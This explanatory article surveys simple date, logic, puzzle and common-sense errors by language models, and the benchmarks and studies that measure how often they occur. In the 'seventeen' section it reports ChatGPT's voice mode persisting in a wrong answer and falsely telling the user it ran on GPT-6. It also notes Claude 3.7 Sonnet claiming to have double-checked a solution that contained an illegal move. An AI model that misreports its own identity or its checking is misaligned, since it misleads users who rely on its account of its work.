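# Simple date, logic and game-state errors in language models, and what they show about reliability

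## The tasks, and how a language model answers them

Large language models are programs that continue a text piece by piece, and chat products such as ChatGPT run on them. They now do research mathematics. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that a 23-year-old without advanced training used a ChatGPT subscription to settle a conjecture of Paul Erdős that professionals had failed to settle. Yet people also report that these programs name the wrong weekday for a date or leave cases out of a short list, mistakes that a schoolchild can check with a calendar and a pencil.

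Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call this profile "jagged". They add that the term is relative to human ability, so a model looks jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern. The term doesn't explain why the simple errors happen. They might reflect a lasting limit of how current models are built, a habit learned in training, or a shortage of thinking time and tools. The cause matters to anyone who relies on the answers, because more time or a calculator would fix a shortage at once, but no amount of further training would remove a limit of the architecture.

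### Four kinds of task

In date arithmetic tasks, the model must find a date, a weekday or an interval. For example, it might have to find the date and weekday 100 days after Saturday, 5 December 2026. The 26 days left in December, 31 in January and 28 in February add up to 85, so the remaining 15 days end on 15 March 2027. The weekday can be found without counting through the months. Since 100 = 14 × 7 + 2, it is two days after Saturday, which is Monday.

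The date and the weekday can be wrong independently. Someone who counts 29 days in February arrives at 14 March but still gets Monday from the division. Someone who counts 5 December itself as day one arrives at Sunday 14 March, which matches the calendar, but both the date and the weekday are a day early. Clock times have irregularities too. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for such problems, gives the example of adding one minute to 1:59 a.m. on the night when clocks go forward, which gives 3:00 a.m.

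State tracking is a different kind of task, which requires keeping the state correct through a series of changes. The state is everything one must know at a given moment to continue correctly, such as which piece stands on which square of a board. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) lists three requirements: a representation of the situation, an understanding of how each action changes it, and a memory that holds the current version.

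In a shell game, for example, three cups stand in a row with a ball under cup 1, in position 1. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 moves the ball to position 2. Swapping the cups in positions 2 and 3 then moves it to position 3, and swapping those in positions 1 and 3 returns it to position 1.

In this example, a player who ignored all three swaps would also answer "position 1", which is correct. Asking for the whole row is safer, because cups 2 and 3 have traded places. Rezaee and colleagues checked for the same problem with a baseline that answers from the starting position and ignores every change. On their task with two possible answers, the baseline was right 39 to 61 per cent of the time after one or more swaps, so a model has to score clearly higher than that before its answers count as evidence of tracking.

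Enumeration means listing every case that meets given conditions, with none missing and none wrong. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch discussed a small instance in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026). Find the digits A to E, with A not zero and repeats allowed, such that ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320. Collecting the columns gives

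10000A + 2000B + 300C + 40D + 5E = 20320.

If A is 1, then B must be 4 or 5, because a smaller B makes the total too small even when the other digits are all 9. The solutions are then 14754, 15078, 15080 and 15104. If A is 2, B must be 0, and the solutions are 20078, 20080 and 20104. Any larger A makes the total too large. Anyone can check each of these seven solutions in a few seconds, but it is harder to be sure that there is no eighth. If the puzzle let A be zero, 09754 would also be a solution.

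A false premise is an untrue or impossible assumption in a question. "What weekday is 30 February 2027?" looks like an ordinary date question but has no answer. The same is true of a question about 2:30 a.m. on a night when the clocks jump from 2:00 to 3:00. The model has to reject such questions, since a careful calculation from a false premise only produces a more convincing mistake. A fair test also needs matching questions with sound premises, because otherwise a model that rejected every question would get full marks.

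### Four routes to an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run through its fixed stack of layers. The layers use the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the layers again.

A language model can sometimes answer a date question from recall, without doing any arithmetic. Many calendars and web pages give the weekday of Christmas 2026, for example, and training pushes a model towards reproducing such text. Recall helps less with counting an interval from an arbitrary date, and it can mislead when a question closely resembles a common one with a different answer.

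If the user wants a single word and the text does not supply it, the model must calculate the answer within a forward pass. For a weekday question, it must find the remainder and shift the weekday before it produces the word "Monday". The model has the same number of layers whether it is tracking three swaps or three hundred, which is why theorists have looked for limits on what one pass can compute. Recalled and calculated answers look the same in the output, so a researcher has to vary the question or examine the model's internals to tell them apart.

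The model can also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate working before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so the text serves as memory. In the shell game, each written step depends only on the ball's last position and the next swap. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) reproduces such a record from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which worked from a video. The ball goes from left to middle, then from middle to right, and then the right and left cups swap. These happen to be the same three swaps as in the example above.

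*Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) tested GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT, on the three-cup game in three ways. The model gave only the final state, listed the intermediate states after reading all the swaps, or wrote the state immediately after each swap. Writing the state after each swap worked best, and its advantage over the other two methods grew with the number of swaps.

Rezaee and colleagues found that written reasoning had both benefits and limits when three people in a line swapped places and the model had to say who stood on which side of whom. Meta's Llama 3 70B was correct 82 per cent of the time after one swap and 54 per cent after two when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it scored between 72 and 90 per cent across one to ten swaps. A chain of thought raised the older GPT-3.5 from 54 to 85 per cent at one swap, but at two swaps it still scored only 56 per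 cent. GPT-4o scored at least 96 per cent at every length from one to ten swaps without being told to show its reasoning. These models are now old and their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. A written record helps a model that updates it correctly, but an error partway through carries into every later line.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, so the user does not have to ask for one.

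The remaining route is tool use, in which the model runs code or calls a program, such as a calendar library, instead of working only in text. One line of code can add 100 days to a date, and a short loop can try all 90,000 five-digit numbers in Gasarch's puzzle. The model then only has to translate the problem into code or a program call, but it can still make mistakes, for instance by including numbers that begin with zero in the loop.

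One of Gasarch's commenters objected that a success of this kind belongs to a larger system that includes the language model. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction between the model and the system, which also has tools and an interface. Someone who needs correct dates on invoices should care about how the whole system performs, but a claim about the architecture needs evidence from the model with its tools switched off.

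People tried several of these routes on Gasarch's puzzle. Gasarch solved it by hand, found the seven solutions, and then asked the free version of ChatGPT whether he had missed any. ChatGPT found only some of the seven. A commenter reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, got it right. Lance Fortnow, who shares the blog with Gasarch, tried a paid version, which wrote a program and found all seven. When he asked it to solve the puzzle by logic instead, it did that too. These were single runs at different times, so they can't show how much each route helps. The puzzle had also circulated on LinkedIn for about three months, so recall may have helped in the later runs. But the different results do show that "ChatGPT got it wrong" is unclear unless the version and the method are given.

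### Why a chat product may skip the thinking

Thinking uses tokens, which cost money and take time. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. A million output tokens cost $10 from GPT-6 Sol, the mid-priced model below the flagship GPT-6 Astra, and $0.50 from the small GPT-6 Luna. If Sol writes 2,000 tokens of working to answer a date question, the answer costs two cents at list price, while a ten-token reply from Luna costs $0.000005. If a billion people each asked one question, the total would be $20 million with Sol and $5,000 with Luna. OpenAI's own costs will differ from its list prices, but savings on this scale would give a company reason to limit how much its models think.

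The way ChatGPT rations reasoning has changed several times. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a router inside ChatGPT chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists the router's criteria as the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions took over once a user reached the usage limit. A date question looks easy, so a router of this kind might well send it to the fast model. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, can itself "decide when to think before responding", according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*.

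That December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. Saving money was one likely motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggests another, which is that reasoning models are slow and most people do not want to wait.

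By August 2026 the choice had moved partly to the user. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), free users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by default and had to press a "Think" button for deeper reasoning, while Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol and a slider to set how much it reasoned before answering. The Decoder objected in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users no longer had access to the company's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the previous free default. Developers who build on the models face a similar choice, and OpenAI advises them in *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) on matching the model and its reasoning effort to the work.

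A report of an error should therefore state the model, the setting and the date, but even someone careful may not know them. When a commenter asked which model had failed on the digit puzzle, Gasarch asked ChatGPT, which answered GPT-5.2. But the exchange in his post was older, and he could only suspect that it came from GPT-5.1.

### Can fail, how often, and cannot

People who discuss these errors often confuse three claims: that a model can fail at a task, that it fails at a certain rate, and that it cannot succeed.

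One authentic transcript proves that a model can fail, but individual reports are good evidence for very little else. People post surprising failures and seldom post the correct answers that came before them. The same question may also get a different answer an hour later, because the model usually picks its tokens partly by chance.

Measuring an error rate requires many questions, a description of where they came from, and a rule for marking the answers. Test suites provide these, and controlled experiments then change one thing at a time, such as the number of swaps, to see what affects the rate. The rate depends on the questions as much as on the model. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, models given extra training on the benchmark's kind of question answered 74.6 to 86.6 per cent of its computer-generated test correctly, but only 36.6 to 45.2 per cent of a separate set called HumanTime-500.

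Small samples also hide rare errors. Rezaee and colleagues used 50 sequences of swaps per experiment. A model that fails 6 per cent of the time would still get all 50 right in about one attempt in twenty (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045), so a perfect score could hide a failure rate too high for a payroll system. Comparisons with benchmark scores can help show whether a high score on difficult problems predicts a low failure rate on easy ones.

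Repeated failures don't prove that a model cannot succeed at a task. A score of 0 out of 50 has the same margin of error as 50 out of 50, and a different prompt or a longer chain of thought may produce correct answers. To show that a model cannot succeed, one needs a mathematical proof about the model or a finding about how it computes its answers. The claim also needs to specify the architecture, the size of the problem, and whether the model may write anything down before answering. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* contains a theorem on how hard it is to track a ball under shuffled cups, but the theorem concerns five or more cups and doesn't rule out a correct answer about three cups and three swaps.

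In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe research in the field as usually moving from simple tests that expose a glaring failure to larger evaluations that check how general it is. They distinguish decisive failure from performance that looks adequate but changes with small variations in the question, a difference that a single average score would hide. They define "fundamental" failures as those that are usually intrinsic to the architecture and appear across many tasks, but they apply the term more loosely. For example, they include biases in judgement, which they trace partly to the architecture but also to human errors in the training text and to the preferences of the people who rate a model's answers. Different training might remove those biases, so calling a failure "fundamental" in this sense does not mean that language models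 cannot avoid it.

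## Individual reports of simple mistakes

### The digit puzzle

Gasarch published his report on the digit puzzle on 22 February 2026. By his account in Computational Complexity, ChatGPT took the right approach and missed only a few cases. Working through the search shows how easily that can happen. Dividing the equation by 5 gives

2000A + 400B + 60C + 8D + E = 4064.

If A is 2, the other four terms must add up to 64, so B is 0 and C is 0 or 1. If C is 0, 8D + E must be 64, so either D is 8 and E is 0, or D is 7 and E is 8. If C is 1, 8D + E must be 4, so D is 0 and E is 4. This gives 20080, 20078 and 20104.

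If A is 1, the other terms must add up to 2064. If B is 5, its term is 2000, which leaves 64 again, so the same three endings give 15080, 15078 and 15104. If B is 4, 464 is left. Since 8D + E can't exceed 81, C must be 7, and the remaining 44 is 8 × 5 + 4, which gives 14754. If B is 3 or less, the remainder is too large for the C, D and E terms to reach.

A solver can miss cases by stopping at the first way of making 64 or by never trying B = 4. One of Gasarch's commenters also admitted to missing the solutions with E = 0 (20080 and 15080) because of a mistake about divisibility. Gasarch thought a student who gave ChatGPT's answer would earn a lot of partial credit, but he would still judge ChatGPT more harshly than the student.

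Fortnow's paid version of ChatGPT later found all seven solutions. He remarked that Gasarch had first asked him about the puzzle in November, and that three months is too long to wait before posting about what ChatGPT can't do. The paid version could also solve the puzzle by logic, so writing code was probably not essential. Another commenter compared the non-reasoning versions to a person who has to answer mathematics questions immediately, on gut feeling. If so, the original mistake came from too little thinking time. But the model had probably also changed between the attempts, and nobody reran the old one with more time.

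### Sliding blocks and tic-tac-toe

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) describes a case from April 2025 in which more thinking did not help with a sliding puzzle. The puzzle has six named pieces on a three-by-three board, and a piece can move into an empty square beside, above or below it. The top row starts with Sun, Leaf and a gap, the middle row with Bell, Snake and Star, and the bottom row with only Flower, in the middle. The task is to reach a given arrangement in as few moves as possible.

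| Piece | Start | Target | Squares to travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | top left | centre | 2 |
| Leaf | top middle | bottom left | 3 |
| Bell | middle left | bottom right | 3 |
| Snake | centre | top left | 2 |
| Star | middle right | top middle | 2 |
| Flower | bottom middle | top right | 3 |

The distances add up to 15, and each move takes one piece one square, so no solution can be shorter than 15 moves. A commenter found a minimal solution of 15 moves by hand: Bell down, Snake left, Flower right, Star up, Flower up, Bell right twice, Leaf down twice, Leaf left, Sun right, Sun down, Star left, Flower up, Snake up.

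Sotala tried the puzzle on five models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking on, wrote that it had double-checked its answer several times. Its seventh move sent Snake left, into Flower, and also to the square where Snake already was. Snake then disappeared from the diagram, and when it came back, Star was missing. When Sotala asked about the move, Claude reworded the description but kept the illegal step. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally. GPT-4.5 took 30 moves and said that was the minimum.

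When Sotala first asked in general terms how one might solve such a puzzle, Claude named a suitable algorithm. Sotala gave it the board in the next message, and it wrote a program and found a 15-move solution. Commenters soon got the same result without the hint. One reported that OpenAI's o3 wrote a breadth-first search, a program that tries every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until it reaches the target. Another got a valid 15-move list from o4-mini on its high setting at the first attempt, and suspected that it had also run a search. When this commenter asked for a proof that 15 was minimal, o4-mini cited the search and missed the short argument from distances.

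The commenter who solved the puzzle by hand had agreed to work only in typed text, without drawings or copying. The commenter forgot having moved Star, confused the current board with the target, and finished about 80 per cent confident in the answer. People evidently lose track of the board under these conditions too, though the commenter noticed the mistakes and went back, which Claude hadn't done.

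In the post's tic-tac-toe example, a player repeatedly beat o1, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI, with the same fork in a single chat. A fork creates two threats, and the opponent can block only one. Correct play guarantees at least a draw in tic-tac-toe. When the player urged o1 to try new strategies, some of those it tried were mirror images of ones that had already failed. In the final game, o1 conceded when the player set up another fork, even though o1 was one move from winning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much the same in a shorter trial.

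Sotala expected that a little training on each of these tasks would fix the errors, but worried that if everything the models had already learned did not carry over to puzzles this simple, they would struggle with anything new. At first Sotala was about 70 per cent confident that reasoning models would not solve this problem, because a longer chain of thought is no use if its steps are illegal. A commenter replied that training on long reasoning was the one place where a model could get feedback on mistakes of this kind, and that companies had not yet taken it very far. Sotala then tried looking at the question from the opposite side, noticed that doing so was itself a general habit that could improve reasoning, and lowered the estimate to 30 per cent at most.

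That seems like the right direction. The failures look like a tendency to start moving pieces around when a better method was available, and o3 stopped doing this within the same month.

### The year after 2026

On 6 January 2026 an X user posted Google's answer to the question "is it 2027 next year" from AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Throws Shade on Google's Gemini* (2026), the summary gave 2026 as next year and 2027 as the year after, which would have been correct a week earlier.

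But out-of-date information can't be the whole explanation. Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, reported that when the news site Futurism asked "is 2027 next year" in the middle of the month, AI Overview now gave the current year correctly as 2026 but still put 2027 two years away, with 2028 coming first. In another instance it gave the current year as 2025. Posts on Reddit suggested that the wrong answers had been appearing for well over a week.

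The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got the question wrong at first. Both answered that 2027 was not next year, then corrected the error in the same reply. Claude did so after writing out the date, 15 January 2026, and adding that next year would be 2027. Google's own Gemini 3 answered correctly.

The self-corrections suggest that the models relied on recall instead of doing a one-step calculation. A model that opens with "No" has committed to an answer before writing anything to check it against, and in most of its training text 2027 was still well in the future. Once the reply included the current year and the next one, the contradiction was easy to spot. Screenshots can't confirm this explanation, since they show neither the settings nor how often the same model answered correctly.

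### From a viral question to a rate

Under Gasarch's post, a commenter who held that language models understand nothing pointed to a video about a model's advice to walk to the car wash. Another commenter replied with an answer from Gemini, which advised driving unless the user had been training to carry a 4,000-pound vehicle. Both answers can be genuine, so it matters how often each comes up. Unusually, several people later measured this.

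In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the car wash question to 53 models through a gateway sold by his company, Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 chose "drive", the correct answer. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). Two were right eight times, GPT-5 was right seven times,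 twelve models were right between one and six times, and 33 were never right.

The models' overall results hardly changed between the two rounds, although Wunderlich writes that they got worse in the second. In the first round, which had a single run, 11 of the 53 models (21 per cent) answered correctly. In the second, each model had ten runs, and 106 of the 530 answers (20 per cent) were correct. The single run was a poor guide to individual models, however. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong ten times in a row, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right in six runs out of ten.

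Ten runs are still not many, because a model that fails one time in ten would get a perfect score in about a third of such tests. The same caution applies to scores of zero. Wunderlich concluded that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it, but two of them, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since given it under other conditions.

The test used each provider's default settings. In a Hacker News discussion of the results, copied on frontpage, one user reported that GPT-5.2 with thinking on was right ten times out of ten. In a later poll of six models, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.2 also chose "drive", while GLM-5, which had scored eight out of ten, chose "walk".

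In a small experiment, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to 30 per cent. Asking the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85 per cent, and combining all the additions raised it to 100 per cent. Jo attributes the effect of this structure to the model having to state the goal before reaching a conclusion, which makes it take the car into account. The results favour that explanation, since giving the model more details about the car helped much less than making it write down what the user was trying to do.

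The improvement can disappear when the model is given other text as well. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same four-part instruction, used alone with Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 100 correct answers out of 100. Inside the longer instructions of a working product, it gave none out of 20 in one version and six out of 20 in another. A Hacker News user saw a similar effect with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect score. In the Claude app, it recommended walking until the user turned off both the stored memories and the biographical information that the app adds to a conversation. These were single tries, but they suggest that a user can honestly report a failure that a test without the added text does not reproduce.

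Wunderlich also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". He compares this with GPT-5's score of seven out of ten, although the people each answered once and GPT-5's score comes from repeated answers by a single model. Users on Hacker News wondered how many respondents had simply clicked the first button.

### When "drive" is the right answer for the wrong reason

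Perplexity's models had correctly answered "drive", but their reasoning had nothing to do with the car. They argued that walking burns calories, that food takes energy to produce, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the repeat runs, Sonar made the same argument but concluded that one should walk.

Li and colleagues designed their study around this problem. They first tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, so researchers can measure the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the results with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that applied the condition correctly would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. In all seven, the preference for walking fell with distance along a similar curve for both destinations,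 though it was lower for the car wash. Six recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, but its curve had the same shape. It gave the right answer because it tended to favour driving to any destination, even a coffee shop 10 metres away. This model had scored one out of ten in Wunderlich's test, so asking differently was enough to turn a near-total failure into a success.

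For models that reveal only their text, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of scenarios. In one member of each pair a hidden condition rules out the easy option, and in the other a small edit removes that condition. Replacing a couch with a lamp, for example, makes it possible to carry the thing. If p_A is how often a model picks the more laborious option when the condition applies, and p_R how often it does so when the condition is gone, its selectivity is

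S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always answers "drive" has a perfect p_A but a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00, but it also chose the laborious option in 18 per cent of the cases where nothing called for it, so its selectivity was 0.82. The later GPT-5.4 had a p_A of 0.92 and chose the laborious option unnecessarily in 31 per cent of cases, for a selectivity of 0.61. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity, 0.88, slightly above the human raters' 0.87. The same raters' judgements also determined which scenarios entered the test, which slightly inflates the human figure.

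These newer models still made the original kind of mistake. In a broader set of 500 prompts, Li and colleagues found that models did worst on questions where some object has to be present, answering 61.5 per cent correctly on average, compared with 82 to 93 per cent for other hidden conditions. GPT-5.4 answered 60.6 per cent of the object questions correctly. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models on the original wording, still recorded 22 votes for walking and 12 for driving.

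Models scored much lower in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve of them on 1,145 similar questions, including one about carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of the questions, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5 per cent. But Wu and colleagues kept only questions that a strong model had already failed, and rewrote those it solved to hide the trap better. They state that the test does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. The paper is more useful for understanding the cause. Models that had noticed the problem and complied anyway could often supply the relevant common sense once the misleading task was removed, so in those cases they had the knowledge but didn't apply it.

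### Which model counted the letters in "seventeen"?

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video posted on 13 September 2026 in which a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three. It spelled the word out correctly, with four Es, but kept answering three after Husk objected. It had also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6, then OpenAI's newest model.

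This was untrue. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which had already failed on the same word in July. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* reported that GPT-Live-1 had answered "two" the day after its release.

Even a viewer who knew the product well could easily have been misled. GPT-Live-1 can pass difficult questions to a stronger model in the background and bring the answer back into the conversation. The stronger model was GPT-5.5 at launch, and OpenAI planned to replace it as new models came out (Willison, 2026). GPT-Live-1 has to decide whether to pass a question on while it talks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes a model that chooses many times a second whether to speak, listen, interrupt or call a tool. In Husk's conversation, it did not pass the question on. Husk asked why a user's objections hadn't prompted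 the model to do so, and the employee conceded that this was a good point.

The video therefore documents a failure of the product, which never used the help available to it, but is not evidence that GPT-6 can't count letters. Anyone who relies on voice mode also depends on the product to use that help when needed. The video also shows that asking a chatbot for its version number, as Gasarch did, is a poor way to find out which model one has tested.

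### After a question becomes famous

In May 2025, Google's AI Overview made an error much like the 2027 one when it kept giving wrong answers to "Is it 2025?". Two days after Android Authority first reported the problem, its article *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025) reported that the answer had been corrected. A Google spokesperson said that the company uses such examples to update its systems and was working on "this type of issue". The correction did not prevent AI Overview from failing seven months later on a question that differed by two words and a year.

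The most famous question asks how many Rs there are in "strawberry". Most models now get it right, but Gizmodo wondered whether they can really count the letters or have just been trained on the answer. GPT-Live-1 failed on both "strawberry" and a second word. Results on the car-wash question are also hard to interpret, because discussion of it is now on the web. When a Hacker News user asked Google Search whether it had heard of a car-wash question that most AI systems get wrong, it named the test, explained the mistake and recommended driving. This shows that the system can find and summarize the discussion well, but not how it would answer a similar question about a bicycle and a repair shop.

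Sotala had foreseen this and said in advance that later models' success on the tasks in the post would not be evidence of improvement. That claim is too strong. A correct answer to the exact prompt may mean little, but correct answers to new boards and reworded questions would be evidence that the weakness had gone. Some testers keep their questions private so that later correct answers will still be informative, as the journalist Kelsey Piper did with a chess test.

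Keeping a question private doesn't show how it was chosen. Husk makes videos of voice mode going wrong, and people rarely post videos of it setting a timer correctly. Google's spokesperson defended AI Overviews by saying that the "vast majority" are helpful and factual, but neither Husk nor the spokesperson gave a count.

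## Tests of date and time arithmetic

A short program can write thousands of date questions and work out the right answers, which makes them well suited to large tests. Researchers have built several such tests since 2024. Failure rates on them depend heavily on the question's wording, the required answer format and the year in question.

### Why dates are harder than ordinary sums

Unlike ordinary addition, adding days to a date requires knowing how long each month is, and February's length depends on the year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 2100 will not be. Someone who knows only that leap years come every four years will get every date right from March 1900 to February 2100, but will make mistakes after that.

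The weekday shift between two dates depends only on the remainder when the number of days between them is divided by seven. An ordinary year has 365 = 52 × 7 + 1 days, so a date falls one weekday later each year, or two if a 29 February comes in between. Four years and one leap day separate Saturday, 5 December 2026 from 5 December 2030, so the weekday moves forward five days, to Thursday. Forgetting the leap day gives Wednesday, which looks just as plausible, and a rough estimate can't expose a wrong weekday the way it can expose a large mistake in an ordinary sum.

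Clock times also depend on local conventions. Clocks skip an hour when they go forward and repeat one when they go back, so "1:30 a.m." can refer to two different moments. Kathmandu is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC, the world's reference time. Honolulu and Kiritimati, both in the Pacific, have the same clock time, but the date on Kiritimati is a day later. A model can't work out these conventions by arithmetic, so it has to remember them or look them up.

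### Earlier tests

Two of the best-known earlier tests, TRAM and Test of Time, date from 2024. Test of Time has one set of questions on arithmetic, such as durations and time zones, and another on "semantics", such as the order of events. Other researchers have divided TRAM's questions in much the same way.

Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, checked whether these labels correspond to real abilities. They trained six small models on one set of questions at a time and tested them on the others. Training raised scores on the same set by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points, but scores on the other benchmark's questions of the same kind changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. If the models had learned date arithmetic in general, much more of the gain should have carried over.

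The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how much each question required each of 18 abilities. Performance depended more on knowledge than on quantitative or logical reasoning, and they concluded that the benchmarks largely reward "remembering how time typically works". The labels were unreliable even within Test of Time. GPT-4o rated quantitative demands as high in 679 semantic questions but only 41 arithmetic ones, partly because some semantic questions ask for a duration or a count.

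Scores also depend on the form of the answer. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* reran the older tests on GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, which answered 89.4 per cent of TRAM's multiple-choice questions correctly but only 43.6 per cent of those that needed a short written answer. The model scored 32.0 per cent on Test of Time, whose marking program counts any answer it can't read as wrong.

### CivilTime-Bench

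*When 1+1 ≠ 2* introduced a benchmark, CivilTime-Bench, in November 2026, partly to distinguish formatting mistakes from calendar mistakes. A program generated 60,011 training questions and 10,000 test questions from templates, mostly with dates from 2024 to 2026. The questions cover clock changes, unusual time zones, the date line, week numbers, working days and time intervals. A further 500 test questions, called HumanTime-500, describe realistic situations such as billing cut-offs and compliance deadlines. GPT-5 Pro wrote these 500 questions, and three people checked them and worked out the answers independently.

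Every answer must take one of five forms:

- the word ABSTAIN, if no valid time exists, as with a time in the hour that the clocks skip
- a date or a week number, such as 2027-03-15 or 2020-W53 (the week that contains 1 January 2021)
- a single time with its offset from UTC, such as 2027-03-14T03:00:00-04:00, which is one minute after 1:59 a.m. in New York that night
- two times separated by a pair of vertical bars, if the clock shows the same time twice
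- a start and an end separated by two dots, for an interval

The marking program extracts the answer from the model's text and standardizes small differences in notation, such as missing seconds. It then gives two scores, one for whether the answer fits any of the five forms and one for whether it matches the correct answer exactly, with no credit for an answer that is one minute out.

The results on HumanTime-500, in per cent, were as follows. "Instructions" means a preamble that sets out the answer forms and the conventions for clock times. The eight examples were given in addition to this preamble.

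| Model | Valid form, minimal prompt | Correct, minimal prompt | Correct, with instructions | Correct, with eight examples | Correct, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 95.6 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 67.8 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8 | 57.8 | 63.0 | 63.6 | not tested |
| Phi-4 14B | 54.0 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.2 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
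| Gemma 2 9B | 56.8 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 41.4 | no valid run |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 51.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no valid run | no valid run | 28.8 | 42.2 | 39.6 |

The open models with valid runs scored between 10.2 and 28.0 per cent with the minimal prompt. Llama often just repeated the question because the researchers used a version that had not been trained to follow instructions.

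These scores are low partly because the prompt did not restate the permitted forms. Only 54 per cent of Phi-4's answers had a valid form, and about half of those were correct. With instructions, all its answers had a valid form and 45 per cent were correct. Its score rose by 17 points, but the share of correct answers among those with a valid form did not rise. Gemma's score and share both rose, so the instructions seem to have helped it with the dates as well as the form.

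GPT-5-nano's apparent decline with eight examples is also misleading because the run returned only 412 of the 500 answers, and the scoring counted the missing 88 as wrong. Of the answers returned, 82 per cent were correct, compared with 80 per cent when the model had two examples.

Qwen's score rose from 13.2 to 51.8 per cent when it was given eight examples of the relevant type of question. The model had not changed, so a lasting limit of its architecture can't explain the mistakes that disappeared. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* also cautions that failures without examples don't necessarily come from a model's architecture.

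After further training (fine-tuning) on the 60,011 generated questions, the models scored 74.6 to 86.6 per cent on the generated test, but only 36.6 to 45.2 per cent on the realistic questions. On the realistic questions, Phi-4 did worse after fine-tuning than it had with instructions alone, and Llama and Qwen did worse than they had with eight examples. Only Mistral clearly improved, even with 68 of its 500 answers missing. The models seem to have learned the question templates better than they learned how the calendar works, much as Abbood and colleagues found with the older tests.

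Inconsistent answer keys may account for a little of the gap. For questions about week numbers, the official answer is a week label in the generated test and a date in HumanTime-500. Those are only 25 of the 500 questions, so they could explain at most five points of a gap of 36 to 47 points. The generated test's answer key also gives the same time twice for 964 of its 1,134 questions about ambiguous times, so these questions don't test whether a model can find both moments.

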